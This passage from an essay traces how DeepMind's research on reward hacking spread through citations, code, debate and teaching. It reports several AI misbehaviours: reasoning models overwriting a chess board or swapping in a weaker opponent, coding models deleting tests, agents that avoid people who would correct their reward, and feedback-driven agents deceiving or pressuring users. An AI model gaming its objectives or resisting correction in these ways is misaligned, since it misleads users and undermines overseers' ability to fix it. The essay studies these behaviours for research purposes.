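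Averages for the whole field have a different weakness because they don't show who is citing the papers. ETO's *The state of global AI safety research* estimates that safety made up about 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022, and that an average safety article had 33 citations, compared with 16 for AI as a whole. The higher average could mean that the rest of AI reads safety research, or that safety researchers often cite one another. CSET's *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety* groups papers by the citations between them, a more suitable method because it can show whether a body of work connects to neighbouring research.

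Some of this exchange is certainly internal. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (2021) examines the impact penalties closely and treats them as a rough substitute for the unspecified part of the reward. One of its authors, David Lindner, later joined Google DeepMind.

Citation databases count a passing mention the same as substantial use. Skalse and colleagues, for example, mention relative reachability in passing but work through the corrupted-reward model in some detail, and each counts as one citation. The databases don't count software use at all. By April 2024, 593 GitHub users had starred the gridworlds code, according to Ecosyste.ms, a directory of open-source projects, although DeepMind had stopped maintaining it. *Making progress in Trustworthy AI using DeepMind's AI Safety Gridworlds* (Ghoor and Shock, 2025), a poster at a workshop of the machine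 learning conference ICML, surveyed the solutions proposed for those gridworlds.

### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton returned to the subject in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They argued that AI has already learned most of what it can from human data, and that future agents will learn mainly from their own interactions, over streams of experience lasting months or years. The agents' rewards would come from measured outcomes. A fitness agent, for example, might learn from a user's heart rate, sleep and step count, and the user's feedback would adjust how the agent combines these signals.

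Unlike "Reward is Enough", this essay addresses misspecified rewards directly. Silver and Sutton expect people to correct a faulty reward gradually as they notice signs of trouble. For example, people would change the reward of an agent told to make paperclips long before it used up the planet's resources. Silver and Sutton concede that people have fewer chances to intervene with autonomous agents and that perfect alignment is not guaranteed.

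Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who also expects powerful AI to rely on reinforcement learning, replied within weeks in *"The Era of Experience" has an unsolved technical alignment problem* (2025). He objected that a capable agent rewarded through its user's feedback has reason to deceive or pressure the user, so the feedback does not work as a safeguard.

The disagreement is about whether the agent will let people correct it. Everitt and colleagues had shown in 2019 that an agent which foresees a change to its reward may avoid the person who would make it. Silver and Sutton could answer that developers already correct faulty rewards all the time, as Xiaomi did with its coding model. That is true of systems whose exploits people can recognise, but Byrnes is worried about systems that are better at hiding them. Google DeepMind had people on both sides of the argument. A few months before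 the essay, its safety team had published MONA, which removes the long-term optimisation that the essay recommends.

### Textbooks, lectures and language models

The 2018 edition of Sutton and Barto's textbook discusses the danger that an agent finds unexpected and harmful ways to earn reward. It traces the warning to Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, and to old stories about wishes granted too literally, and it refers readers to Bostrom. Students who learned about the problem from the textbook would not have associated it with DeepMind.

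Students might meet DeepMind's examples in a lecture without learning who collected them. In *Reward Hacking*, a lecture for the University of Illinois's artificial intelligence course in spring 2026, Hasegawa-Johnson teaches the flipped Lego block with a link to DeepMind's article. He also links to Krakovna's spreadsheet, which he calls an entertaining list, without naming her. Citation indexes will not record either use. His title is the older term from "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", and he gives "specification gaming" and "clever Hans" as alternatives. Clever Hans was a horse in early twentieth-century Germany that appeared to do arithmetic, and Sebastian Lapuschkin and colleagues borrowed the name for a 2019 study in *Nature Communications*. The lecture's other game example, a pinball program that nudged the table indefinitely to keep the ball on a scoring switch, comes from that study.

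Much of the rest of the lecture covers language models. Hasegawa-Johnson describes a 2025 experiment in which reasoning models, told to beat a strong chess program, overwrote the board or replaced their opponent with a weaker copy. These cases are newer than DeepMind's and easier for students to connect with software they use.

Language models probably did more than the early papers to spread the idea of reward hacking, since an engineer whose model deletes the tests has to deal with the problem even if she has never read about it. In 2022, six years after "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", Skalse and colleagues could name only one peer-reviewed paper that focused specifically on reward hacking. In that paper, Pan and colleagues found it in five of nine settings. By 2026, the makers of coding models were reporting exploits in their own training runs and using other models to look for more.

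The early papers may still have shaped how such engineers describe the problem, and the training of language models on human judgements grew partly out of DeepMind's joint work with OpenAI. In his lecture, Hasegawa-Johnson uses the Lego block to explain the mechanism and language models to show why it matters. His practical advice, to watch the real goal closely and audit outcomes often, comes from neither DeepMind's theory nor its experiments.
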